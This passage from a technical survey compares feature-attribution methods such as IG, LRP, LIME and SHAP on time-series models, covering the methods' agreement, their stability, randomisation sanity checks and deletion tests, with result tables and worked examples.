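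Roughness in the scores also affects how much agreement a study finds. Suppose two methods highlight the same 100 consecutive time steps in a FordA recording, but one gives its top 50 scores to the odd steps and the other to the even steps. The Jaccard overlap between their top 50 steps is zero, although an engineer would look at the same part of the recording with either method. Averaging the scores over segments of ten steps would show the agreement.

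### Agreement about channels and about timing

Summing scores over time can instead hide a real disagreement. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) shows how large the gap can be. Its model searches overnight recordings for arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep. The recordings include brain waves, eye movements, muscle tension, breathing and pulse.

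The study compared DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP, which are related to LRP and IG, on one randomly chosen arousal. DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the network, much as LRP passes back the output value. GradientSHAP is a version of expected gradients, the variant of IG that uses many baselines, and adds slight noise to the input. Both methods used random noise as the baseline, so a difference in baselines cannot explain their disagreement.

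The study ranked the channels by adding up each one's positive scores over time, and the two methods' rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.93. Muscle tension, abdominal breathing and the left eye were the top three channels in both rankings. But within a single channel, the two methods' scores over time were only weakly correlated for most channels, and moderately correlated only for abdominal breathing.

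The weak correlations probably overstate the disagreement somewhat, because unimportant moments dominate them. In the leading channels, the largest bursts of relevance visibly lined up. The pulse is more worrying, because DeepLIFT ranked it second among the channels across all the events in the study, yet in the event examined here the two methods agreed less about its timing than about that of any other channel. The sleep specialists in the study saw dots on individual moments of each trace, which is the level of detail where agreement was weakest.

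A small example with invented scores shows how both results can hold at once. Methods A and B score two engine channels over four time steps:

| Channel and method | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel flow, A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Fuel flow, B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Core speed, A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Core speed, B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 |

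The channel sums are identical, so the methods agree that fuel flow matters more. But within each channel they rank the time steps in opposite orders, with a correlation of −1. Over all eight points the correlation is 0.52, because the large difference between the channels outweighs the reversed timing. The methods have neither of their top two points in common. An engineer can use either method to decide which sensor to inspect, but the two give different answers about when the fault began.

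Summing scores over time can also create disagreement. Suppose methods A and B both give altitude a score of 1 at one of 160 time steps and zero at the others. Method A gives fan speed zero throughout, while method B gives it 0.01 at every step. Both methods rank the same point first, but method B's total for fan speed is 1.6, so it ranks fan speed above altitude.

High agreement in other studies may partly come from aggregation. Šarčević and Frid compared methods on EEG models that detect depression and found a Kendall's tau of 0.93 between IG and Grad-CAM, which scores the input by using gradients at an inner layer of the network. Tau was 0.89 between IG and a method that shuffles input values. Their maps show importance by electrode, so these figures probably describe rankings of 19 channels rather than of single time points. If so, IG and Grad-CAM order only about 6 of the 171 pairs of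 electrodes differently. DeepSHAP, which applies DeepLIFT with many baselines, agreed noticeably less with the other methods.

Coarse rankings also contain few items, so chance affects their correlations more. *EEG-Xplain* (2026) divided EEG recordings into patches of time and compared each method's ranking of the patches with the drop in the model's confidence. For the EEGMamba model, with five patches, SHAP had a correlation of 1 with this drop and LIME had one of −0.3. SHAP's ranking therefore matched the ranking by confidence drop, so LIME's correlation with SHAP must also be −0.3. This is weak evidence of disagreement, because correlations between random rankings of five items have a standard deviation of 0.5, and about one in 15 is 0.8 or higher.

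### Training a model so that methods agree

How well two methods agree also depends on the model. Schwarzschild and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards agreement between the gradient and IG. On a tabular data set of Californian house prices, the share of feature pairs that these two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was used in training, rose from 56% to 79%. If there are no ties, Kendall's tau rose from 0.12 to 0.58. On a separate electricity data set, the added term lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

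The added term favours networks whose gradient stays nearly constant between the baseline and the input, so Schwarzschild and colleagues expected it to make the models more linear. High agreement may therefore mean that a model is simple in this region, not that either method is especially good. Even for a linear model, the gradient and IG can rank the inputs differently.

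## How stable each ranking is

A ranking can change when the method is rerun, when the noise in the readings differs slightly, when the window moves forward, or when the model changes. Papers use words such as "stability", "robustness", "consistency" and "sensitivity" for different ones of these cases, so their figures are often not comparable.

| What changes | Desired result | Typical obstacle |
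|---|---|---|
| Nothing, the method just runs again | The same ranking | Random sampling, as in LIME |
| The readings, by a little noise | Nearly the same ranking | Sudden jumps in the model's slope |
| The window, by a few time steps | The same order for the readings in both windows | Scores that depend on a reading's place in the window |
| The model, whose weights become random | A different ranking | Scores that mostly reflect the readings |

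### Five methods on the engine network

Solís-Martín and colleagues compared saliency, LRP, LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM on their convolutional network for remaining engine life. They averaged each measure over 256 test windows. Four of their measures show clear differences:

- **Identity** requires exactly the same scores when a method explains the same window twice.
- **Stability** compares different windows. For each window, it takes the distances to the other windows and the distances between the corresponding attributions, and computes Spearman's correlation between the two lists.
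- **Selectivity** measures how quickly the prediction error grows when the top-ranked points are removed first.
- **Acumen** replaces the most important points, explains the altered window and checks whether those points have dropped to the bottom of the ranking.

| Method and replacement value | Identity | Stability | Selectivity | Acumen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 1.000 | 0.055 | 0.450 | 0.516 |
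| LRP | 1.000 | −0.037 | 0.599 | 0.495 |
| LIME, zero | 1.000 | 0.554 | 0.835 | 0.753 |
| LIME, one | 1.000 | 0.349 | 0.728 | 0.069 |
| LIME, segment mean | 0.004 | 0.130 | 0.573 | 0.685 |
| LIME, normal noise | 0.008 | 0.131 | 0.582 | 0.677 |
| LIME, uniform noise | 0.012 | 0.109 | 0.560 | 0.577 |
| SHAP, zero | 1.000 | 0.226 | 0.800 | 0.761 |
| SHAP, one | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.692 | 0.349 |
| SHAP, mean or noise | 0.000 | 0.027 to 0.037 | 0.581 to 0.582 | 0.501 to 0.505 |
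| Grad-CAM | 1.000 | 0.653 | 0.741 | 0.435 |

Identity requires an exact match, so a difference in the sixth decimal place counts as a failure even if the ranking stays the same. LIME's three low scores correspond to 1, 2 and 3 windows out of 256. Low scores are unsurprising when noise replaces the masked segments, because each run uses new random values.

The low score for mean replacement is harder to explain. A segment's mean is a fixed number, like zero or one, and LIME gave identical scores for every window when it used those two values. Random masks can't explain the gap, because all five versions of LIME use them. SHAP shows the same pattern, so the cause is probably how the experiments were run, for example with random seeds fixed for only some settings. The paper doesn't explain the score, so the 0.004 is weak evidence against mean replacement.

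The stability measure tests whether windows that are far apart also have attributions that are far apart, not whether attributions stay similar when a reading changes slightly. A linear model has the same gradient for every window, so its gradient ranking never changes, yet the correlation is undefined because all distances between attributions are zero. In a nearly linear model, the small differences between gradients may follow no pattern, which would give a score near zero, like the 0.055 for saliency. LIME with zeros scores each segment by the sum of its weights times its readings, so the scores change with the window and the correlation can be high.

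This is probably only part of the explanation. LRP scores also depend directly on the readings, yet LRP had the lowest stability. In a linear model, LIME would be equally stable with ones or zeros as the replacement value, because that value cancels out when two attributions are subtracted, but on the engine network its stability differed between the two. LIME may also benefit from scoring whole segments, since those scores can vary less than 3,200 separate ones. Grad-CAM also scores regions and had the highest stability, although Solís-Martín and colleagues had searched over network layers and two weighting factors for its best setting.

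LIME with zeros had the highest selectivity, and SHAP with zeros came second. The paper's example of removing a point is setting it to zero, and it used zeros for saliency, LRP and Grad-CAM. If it also used zeros for the other rows, the test favours LIME and SHAP with zeros, because they base their scores on the same change. Acumen has a similar problem, because if the test sets important points to zero, LIME with zeros will give them low scores almost automatically.

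### Slight noise in the readings

Mercier and colleagues use "sensitivity" to mean how much an attribution changes when the input changes slightly, so lower values are better. They computed it for one sample from each of their six data sets. The table also includes occlusion, which masks one short stretch of the input at a time.

| Data set | Saliency | Gradient times input | IG | LIME | Occlusion |
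|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.06 |
| CharacterTrajectories | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| ECG5000 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| FaceDetection | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 1.56 | 0.05 |
| FordA | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| UWaveGestureLibraryAll | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.04 |

If the measure divides the change by the size of the original scores, as common software does, a value of 1 means the change is as large as the original scores. LIME was less stable than saliency on every data set except ECG5000, and it did worst on FaceDetection, which has the most points per sample.

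The other three methods that use random samples (GradientSHAP, KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling) ranged from 0.19 to 1.09, while the remaining methods all stayed below 0.23. Part of LIME's sensitivity is therefore probably variation between runs, because the noisy input may get new masks as well as new readings. Mercier and colleagues fixed the random seeds, which makes the whole experiment repeatable but doesn't ensure that the original and noisy inputs get the same masks.

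Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, found a similar order. They added noise with 1% of the data's standard deviation and averaged the change in the scores over ten draws. On a residual network, LIME's scores changed more than IG's on all five data sets and more than saliency's on four. For the heartbeats in ECG5000, the average change was 0.0188 for LIME, 0.0094 for saliency and 0.0036 for IG. *XTSC-Bench* (2023), a benchmark of synthetic series that included a version of LIME adapted to time series, also found that the methods lacked robustness, especially on series with several channels.

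The gradient can change suddenly even when it is computed exactly. In the three-input sensor network, the first term is $1.25\min(x_1, 1)$. If noise moves $x_1$ from 1.01 to 0.99, the output falls by only 0.0125, but the gradient jumps from 0 to 1.25 and LRP-0 jumps from 0 to about 1.24. With a reference of zero, IG and LIME only move from 1.25 to about 1.24. The gradient's jump is accurate, but it doesn't help a user who wants to know what the reading contributed.

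For a single neuron $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$ with a smooth activation function $H$, adding noise $\delta$ changes the gradient by at most

$$\|w\|^2\,\|\delta\|\,\max|H''|$$

Large weights and strong curvature $H''$ therefore make the gradient less stable. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) identifies the same two factors and, for IG, also the distance between input and baseline. A ReLU has no finite curvature at its kink, so the gradient can jump there.

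IG can also be unstable in deep networks. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) reports that imperceptible changes to an input can drastically alter IG maps while the prediction stays the same. The paper's variant of IG reweights the gradients along the path to dampen irregular ones, and a temperature setting controls the trade-off between stability and the information the gradients carry.

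### Why LIME does well in one study and badly in another

On the engine network, LIME with zeros looks far steadier than saliency, but saliency looks steadier in Mercier and colleagues' figures. Most of this conflict disappears when how closely scores track differences between windows is separated from how much they change under noise. Suppose LIME's scores track those differences well, varying by about 10 between dissimilar windows and by about 1 when a little noise is added. Their correlation is high, but noise still changes them noticeably. A gradient that varies by 0.1 between windows without any pattern, and by 0.01 under noise, would have a correlation near zero but change much less under noise in absolute terms.

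The two studies also ran different versions of LIME. Solís-Martín and colleagues masked segments, and when they replaced them with zeros, LIME returned identical scores on every rerun. Mercier and colleagues' LIME probably scored each point separately, using random samples. Mercier and colleagues' sensitivity figures come from one sample per data set, so small gaps such as 0.11 against 0.10 could easily reverse on another sample. LIME's much larger values are harder to dismiss.

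### Repeated runs of LIME

LIME's sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. Suppose two segments have true coefficients of 0.50 and 0.45, and LIME estimates each from 1,000 samples, with independent errors and a standard error of 0.05. LIME ranks them in the wrong order in about 24% of runs, and two runs give different orders about 36% of the time. With 16,000 samples, the standard error is a quarter as large and the order is wrong in about 0.2% of runs. If the true coefficients were equal, adding samples would not make the order more stable.

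LIME's rankings can vary greatly between runs on time series. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained an LSTM to predict sepsis from 24 hourly records of 25 variables, then ran LIME 20 times on each of two patients, with 1,000 samples per run. LIME treated each of the 600 values as a separate feature. The Jaccard overlap between runs was 0.31 to 0.37 for the top feature and 0.18 to 0.26 for the top five. Two sets of one feature either match or don't, so only about a third of all pairs of runs agreed on the most important value.

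Their remedy, S-LIME, chooses the number of samples automatically. It selects features one at a time with the lasso, which at each step adds the feature most strongly correlated with what the linear model has not yet explained. Before adding a feature, S-LIME compares the two strongest candidates, with correlations $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$, and accepts the leader only if

$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > Z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2}{n}}$$

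where $n$ is the number of samples, $\hat\sigma^2$ is the estimated variance of the difference for a single sample, and $Z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for an error rate of 5%. The factor of 2 is there because a repeated run would have its own sampling error. If the lead is too small, S-LIME increases the number of samples and starts again. A lead equal to the square root in the formula, for instance, requires $1.645^2$, or about 2.7, times as many samples.

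With S-LIME, the overlap rose to 1.0 for the top three features and to between 0.78 and 1.0 for the top four and top five. S-LIME could use up to 100,000 samples, a hundred times as many as LIME, so LIME might also have done well with a similar number. S-LIME's advantage is that the user doesn't have to guess how many samples to use, though it still needs an upper limit because it would otherwise run forever when two features are equally important. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a linear model with a few features may approximate a recurrent network poorly, which more samples would not fix.

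*OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) adjusts the kernel width instead. A wide kernel gives weight to samples over a larger area, which makes the coefficients steadier, but a straight line fits the model less well there. The user sets a target for the fit, such as an $R^2$ of 0.9, and OptiLIME searches for the widest kernel that meets it. Visani and colleagues also recommend dropping the ridge penalty, because the model's outputs contain no random noise to smooth out. They tested the method on tabular health data, where it took about two minutes per person.

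Changing the kernel width also changes what LIME measures, as the alarm example with two bursts of vibration showed, so OptiLIME may produce more stable scores that measure something different. It can also choose different widths for different inputs, which makes sense for explaining each prediction separately but makes it harder to compare scores between windows.

Using fewer segments is often a simpler way to make LIME's rankings more stable. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, ran LIME repeatedly on scanned pages. The average Spearman correlation between runs was 0.98 when they divided each page into a 4 × 4 grid, but 0.43 with a standard segmentation for photos. When they combined boxes around the text with a grid for the rest of the page, the correlation fell from 0.84 for a 4 × 4 grid to 0.62 for a 30 × 10 grid. The details may differ for time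 series, but the cause is the same. With more segments, LIME has to estimate more coefficients from the same number of samples.

Users can also report how certain each rank is. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) runs a method many times and measures how much the distributions of the features' scores overlap. If the scores of fuel flow and core speed overlap heavily, reporting a tie is more honest than reporting the order from the last run.

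### Moving the window

A monitoring system usually explains overlapping windows. If a 160-step window of engine data moves forward by one step, 159 of its time steps stay the same, so an engineer would expect the explanation to change little.

Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, simulated this with five single-channel data sets. They placed each series at the start, middle or end of one column in a longer four-column window and filled the rest with random noise. They then compared a method's rankings of the series' points across the three positions. The table gives the range of Kendall's tau for IG across the data sets.

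| Network | Kendall's tau for IG |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.77 to 0.95 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.05 to 0.19 |
| Transformer | 0.03 to 0.32 |

The LSTM's high tau values are less meaningful than they look, because Balestra and colleagues found that its importance was concentrated at the last time steps wherever the series was. Only 17% to 46% of the top-ranked points lay within the real series, which filled 15% of the window. The fading recurrent model $h(t) = 0.9\,h(t-1) + x(t)$ shows how this concentration produces agreement. Its gradient ranks readings from latest to earliest, whatever their values. Moving the window forward by one step multiplies the gradient of every shared reading by 0.9, so their order stays the same and tau is 1.

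The low values for the other networks may overstate the problem, because the series moved by a third or two thirds of its length, much further than a window that slides by one step. It may also be correct for a model to treat a reading differently once it is no longer recent. Balestra and colleagues allow for this by comparing only the order of the scores, but the order can also change if a network responds to particular positions.

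In a second test, they swapped the column containing the series with a noise column. IG's tau was again high for the LSTM (0.70 to 0.97) and low for the convolutional network (0.07 to 0.25). But they trained a new classifier for the swapped data, so these figures also reflect differences between the two trained models.

Both tests show how strongly stability can depend on the network. Elangovan and Ting (2026) give a similar example from chest X-rays in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*. They measured how much heat maps from before and after fine-tuning overlapped, using two relatives of Grad-CAM. InceptionV3 was more stable than DenseNet201 with LayerCAM (0.78 against 0.70) but less stable with Grad-CAM++ (0.64 against 0.69).

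Balestra and colleagues did not test LIME or LRP. If LIME's segments start at the edge of the window, their borders also move across the data as the window slides. In the earlier heartbeat example, a border may split the pattern after the window moves a few steps, changing the score from 1 for the whole pattern to 0.5 for each half. Tying the borders to clock time avoids this, apart from incomplete segments at the two ends of the window.

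### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes two tests in which a good method's attributions should change. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, in one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer to the input layer. The second trains the same architecture on shuffled labels until it has memorised them. If the new attributions are still similar to the original ones in either test, the method reveals little about what the model learned.

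On image networks, the gradient passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, failed the weight test because its maps stayed nearly the same. For IG and gradient times input, the Spearman correlation of signed scores dropped to about zero soon after the top layers were randomized, but the correlation of absolute scores stayed high.

The input itself causes the difference. The following invented example uses a linear model with four readings. Each score is a reading times its weight, as in gradient times input, LRP-0 and IG with a baseline of zero.

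| | Input A | Input B | Input C | Input D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Trained weight | 0.5 | −0.8 | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Random weight | −0.9 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| Score with trained weight | 5 | −3.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Score with random weight | −9 | 2.8 | −0.4 | 0 |

Both models give the order A, B, C, D by absolute value, so the correlation is 1 even though their weights are unrelated. With signed scores, the correlation is −1 in this example and would average about zero over many sets of random weights. A point may therefore rank high by absolute value mainly because its reading is far from zero, which in standardised sensor data means far from the channel's average.

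Mercier and colleagues ran both tests on time series and show the results for CharacterTrajectories, a set of pen movements. Attributions from a model trained on shuffled labels had Spearman correlations of only 0.05 to 0.2 with the originals. These correlations were about three times as high for IG and gradient times input as for saliency, which fits the explanation above. Randomising upper layers lowered the correlation by 0.5 or more for every method except guided backpropagation. Randomising the first layer was enough to make all the attributions unrelated to the originals.

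LIME's rankings changed completely in the randomisation tests, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how much they vary when LIME is rerun on the same model. A method that returned random numbers would pass every randomisation test. The tests therefore support a method only if its rankings correlate clearly more strongly between reruns on the same model than between the original and randomised models.

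A low reported correlation can be an artefact. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applied the weight test to LIME and KernelSHAP on an image network. Once all the weights were random, the output no longer depended on which patches were masked, and both methods returned constant maps. A constant map has no ranking to correlate, so the paper sets the similarity to zero by convention.

A correct method can also fail a randomisation test, which checks whether the ranking changes when the model's parameters are randomised. In the recurrent model $h(t) = a\,h(t-1) + x(t)$, the gradient is exact, but it ranks the readings from latest to earliest for every value of $a$ between 0 and 1, so randomising $a$ within that range leaves the ranking unchanged. The order comes from the architecture, and something similar may happen in untrained LSTMs.

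Sanity-check results also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) placed several objects in each image and trained models to classify different ones. Guided backpropagation passed the checks on these tasks, so its earlier failure was partly due to the original images and labels.

### Steady rankings that are wrong

A map that gives every point the same score is perfectly stable under reruns, noise and a moving window, as is an alphabetical ranking of the channels. Dynamask, one of the 12 methods in Mercier and colleagues' comparison, comes close to such a map because it pushes each point's score to either 0 or 1. Slight noise didn't change the result, so its sensitivity was exactly zero on all six data sets. But it can hardly rank the points within each group, because their scores are so similar.

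LIME's results on spoken digits in Rezaei and Liu's study show the same weakness. LIME was about four times as stable as saliency, but deleting the points it marked as important changed no predictions, while deleting those marked by saliency changed 81% of them. With default settings, LIME had picked only a few points, and they were irrelevant.

Randomising the model exposes methods that return a constant map or a fixed order of time steps, but it doesn't detect every wrong ranking. A method that reversed the gradient's ranking would have the same Spearman correlation between any two of its rankings as the gradient does. It would therefore get the same result as the gradient under reruns, noise, a moving window and random weights, even though it ranked the most important point last.

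## Removing the top-ranked points as a test

A ranking can survive reruns, noise and a moving window and still put the wrong points first. The deletion test compares the ranking with the model's own behaviour. In its usual form it has four steps:

1. Rank the points of a window once with the method under test.
2. Replace the top 1% with another value, such as zero, and run the model on the altered window.
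3. Continue with the next 1%, and record the output each time.
4. Plot the output against the share of replaced points. A small area under this curve means that the output fell early.

The test assumes that changing the points a model relies on alters its prediction more than changing other points. Since most models' predictions shift somewhat after any change, the result needs a control, usually the same test with the points removed in random order. The insertion test instead starts from a window of replacement values, restores the top-ranked points first and measures how soon the original prediction returns.

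Some studies record the output for the predicted class, and others record accuracy over a whole data set. Jang and colleagues object to accuracy because it depends on the true labels as well as the model. If a fault detector relies on a misleading sensor, deleting that sensor's readings can make the detector more accurate, even though the ranking correctly put them first.

The word "deletion" is slightly misleading, because the test replaces each deleted reading with another value so that a network built for 160 time steps still receives 160 values.

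### Three kinds of network

Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*, ran an early version of the test on ten data sets, nine from a public archive and one of heartbeats. They replaced all points with scores above the 90th percentile at once and measured how far accuracy fell. These are the average falls when zero was the replacement value:

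| Ranking | CNN | LSTM | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LRP | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Random | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The CNN had one convolutional layer, while the ResNet is a much deeper convolutional network. LRP did best of the three methods on both. Saliency did best on the LSTM but worse than a random order on the ResNet. The ResNets came from earlier papers on the data sets, when those papers included one, so the last column may cover fewer data sets than the others.

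Schlegel and colleagues tried three other replacements, and the order of saliency and LRP stayed the same on the LSTM and the ResNet. On the CNN, the order reversed when they replaced each reading with the maximum minus the reading. Accuracy fell by 0.45 for saliency and 0.39 for LRP, but it also fell by 0.45 for the random order. This replacement apparently disrupted the network's predictions wherever it was applied, so the test no longer separated good rankings from bad ones.

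LIME did worse than random on all three networks. Schlegel and colleagues suspect that the large number of time points and LIME's linear model caused this. They treated every time point as a separate feature, so LIME had to estimate hundreds of coefficients for the longer series. The threshold may also have put LIME at a disadvantage. If LIME gave only a few points a nonzero score, fewer than 10% of the points would lie above the 90th percentile, and the test would change less of the series than it did for the other methods.

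When the test replaced the stretch starting at each top-ranked point with that stretch's mean, LIME beat the random order on the CNN (0.17 against 0.10) and the LSTM (0.07 against 0.03). The results are therefore weak evidence against LIME in general, and they provide very little evidence about LIME with segments.

### Tests that replace readings with zeros

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models*, found a clearer pattern in brain recordings (EEG). They tested seven methods on two convolutional networks and three data sets covering imagined movements, reactions to a spelling program's mistakes, and drowsiness while driving. They replaced every removed point with zero.

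For gradient times input, IG, LRP and DeepLIFT, replacing less than 10% of the points brought the probability of the predicted class below 0.2 in every condition. Saliency and two related methods mostly did no better than replacing points in a random order.

In a second test, Cui and colleagues set short random stretches of single channels to zero and compared the change in output with the sum of the scores in each stretch. The median correlations were between 0.4 and 1 for the first four methods and mostly around 0 for saliency. LRP equals gradient times input on one of the networks, which uses only ReLUs, so the success of these two methods on that network is not independent evidence.

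Cui and colleagues use a linear model to partly explain the gap. If the output is a sum of terms $w_i x_i$, setting reading $i$ to zero changes the output by exactly $w_i x_i$. Gradient times input, LRP-0 and IG with a baseline of zero all return this value, while the gradient returns $w_i$. For a linear model, the methods' definitions alone therefore determine which ones do best on the test.

Mercier and colleagues ran an insertion test on the six data sets from their comparison of methods, again using zeros for the missing points. The table shows the percentage of points they had to restore, starting with those ranked most important, before 90% of the predictions matched the original ones, so lower is better.

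| Data set | Saliency | Gradient times input | IG | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CharacterTrajectories | 34 | 16 | 12 | 15 |
| ECG5000 | 32 | 18 | 11 | 8 |
| FaceDetection | 48 | 26 | 63 | 49 |
| FordA | 88 | 69 | 70 | 79 |
| UWaveGestureLibraryAll | 20 | 12 | 12 | 13 |

Saliency again did worst of the four on most data sets. LIME did much better than in the study by Schlegel and colleagues and needed the fewest points on the heartbeats in ECG5000. On the Anomaly data, all 12 methods in the study tied at just 1% of the points, perhaps because the network gives a window of zeros the most common label. We probably can't learn anything about the methods from that tie.

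### How the replacement value picks the winner

The three-input sensor network from the section on why the methods disagree shows how much the test's result depends on the replacement values. The network's readings are 2, 1 and 3, its output is 3.75, and each of the four methods ranked the readings in a different order. The table shows the output after replacing the first one or two readings in each order, once with zeros and once with ones.

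| Method | Order | Zeros: after one | Zeros: after two | Ones: after one | Ones: after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $x_2, x_3, x_1$ | 1.25 | 1.25 | 3.75 | 1.75 |
| IG | $x_3, x_1, x_2$ | 1.75 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| LRP-0 | $x_3, x_2, x_1$ | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| LIME | $x_2, x_1, x_3$ | 1.25 | 0 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

LIME has the best ranking when the removed points are replaced with zeros, because the output falls fastest, but the worst when they are replaced with ones, because replacing $x_2$ and $x_1$ then doesn't change the output. LRP-0 moves from last place with zeros to a tie for first with ones, even though the network and the four rankings are the same in both tests.

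Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, found the same dependence in trained networks. They tested seven methods with 16 replacements on three data sets. In each series, they replaced the points that scored above a threshold, which they lowered from the 99th percentile of the scores until the predicted class changed or the threshold reached the 25th. They then counted the series whose predicted class changed, treating a higher count as better.

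| Data set and replacement | Saliency | IG | Occlusion | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FordA, points set to zero | 1,744 | 1,746 | 2,029 | 1,743 |
| FordA, stretches set below the data's range | 2,088 | 1,768 | 1,639 | 2,049 |
| ElectricDevices, points set to zero | 7,227 | 8,566 | 5,249 | 7,944 |
| ElectricDevices, points set below the data's range | 8,261 | 7,926 | 5,581 | 7,893 |

On FordA, occlusion does best when the removed points are replaced with zeros, and saliency does best when they are replaced with very low values. On ElectricDevices, IG beats saliency by more than 1,300 series with zeros but loses to it with very low values. It is unclear what "saliency" means here, because Schlegel and Keim describe it in one place as the gradient multiplied by the input.

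In a linear model, replacing reading $x_i$ with a value $r$ changes the output by $w_i(x_i - r)$. Suppose one reading is 2 with a weight of 1, and another is 0.5 with a weight of 3. With $r = 0$, the changes are 2 and 1.5, so the test ranks the first reading higher, as gradient times input does. With $r = -10$, the changes are 12 and 31.5, so the test ranks the second reading higher, as the plain gradient does. As $r$ moves further from the data, the readings matter less and the test's ranking gets closer to that of the weights.

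The deletion test is therefore partly circular. Setting the removed points to zero favours methods that also define absence as zero, such as gradient times input, IG with a zero baseline and LIME with zero masks, while replacing them with extreme values favours the gradient. The results of Han and colleagues on tabular data, described earlier, fit this pattern.

A method has an advantage when it represents missing points the same way the test does, but it can still score poorly. Occlusion usually masks stretches of the series with zeros, which may be why it ranked first on FordA. On ElectricDevices, however, it ranked last of the seven methods with all 16 ways of replacing the removed points.

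A second problem with the FordA counts is that six of the seven methods changed almost the same number of predictions, between 1,743 and 1,746 out of 3,601, for every replacement of single points. This suggests that the network eventually puts every altered series into the same class, in which case the test only counts the series that started in the other one. By the 25th percentile, three quarters of the points have a new value, so the order in which they changed hardly matters. Schlegel and Keim suspect something similar for the related FordB data, where they think the network checks whether some values lie in a certain range and assigns everything else to the other class.

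Schlegel and Keim recommend using several replacements and combining the results. This helps only if the replacements differ. In standardised data, zero and the overall mean are nearly the same value, so averaging over both counts one test twice. *Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* uses four replacements that differ more from each other. They are constant values or random noise, based on either the single time step or the whole series. The paper also measures the damage on a committee of other accurate classifiers. This tests whether a ranking identifies parts of the series that are useful for classification in general, not whether it explains one particular model.

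In November 2026, *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* repeated its deletion test with three different replacements for the deleted values. Its classifier represents each stretch of a series as a set of shares that add up to one. Replacing the shares with zeros gives an input the classifier could never receive, so the paper also uses equal shares and the average shares from the training data.

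Other tests are more obviously circular. Sarpong and Commey point out that some evaluations check whether the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Methods with the completeness property pass this test on any model. A method can also optimise for the deletion test directly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises image rankings for the areas under the insertion and deletion curves, so a high score on those curves mainly shows that the optimisation worked. The paper does vary the replacement in its evaluation, because such scores are sensitive to it.

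### Keeping the altered series realistic

Replacing points can also produce series unlike anything in the training data. Šimić and colleagues saw the probability of a class drop from 1 to 0 after minimal changes, whether or not the changed points were relevant. The fault detector from the section on LIME would behave this way because it responds to any large jump. Deleting almost any point from a steady signal creates a jump, so every ranking would score well on this test.

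Deleting the lowest-ranked points first exposes this problem. With a good ranking and a suitable replacement, the output should hardly change at first. The fault detector's output would change at once, which shows that the replacement caused the change. *Perturbation Effect* (Simic, Sabol and Veas, 2022) showed on time series that the usual measure is misleading if it ignores the low-ranked points. A simple correction is to measure the area between the curves for the two deletion orders. The paper's own measures also give more weight to early differences and account for how consistently a method separates important from unimportant points across a data set.

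Their larger 2025 study covered 12 attribution methods, 23 replacements and five kinds of network. No method or replacement was best in every case. The choice of replacement mattered more than the size of the replaced regions.

One older remedy, called ROAR, also deletes the top-ranked points from the training data and trains a new network on the result, so that the altered test series resemble the training data. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2023) object in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* that the new network might not use the same points as the old one. Suppose a network relies entirely on one of two identical temperature sensors. After ROAR deletes that sensor's top-ranked points, the new network can use the other sensor without losing accuracy, so a correct ranking looks worthless.

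Turbé and colleagues instead prepare the network for the test before anyone explains it. During training, they replace up to 80% of each series with random noise, in blocks of one to seven time steps. The deletion test later uses the same kind of noise, so the network has already seen damaged series. They measure the relative fall in the predicted class's probability as the test replaces more points, and take the area under that curve. Here a larger area is better. These are some of the results for electrocardiograms:

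| Ranking | LSTM | CNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.326 | 0.313 | 0.581 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.348 | 0.341 | 0.619 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.099 | 0.025 | 0.150 |
| Random | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.156 |

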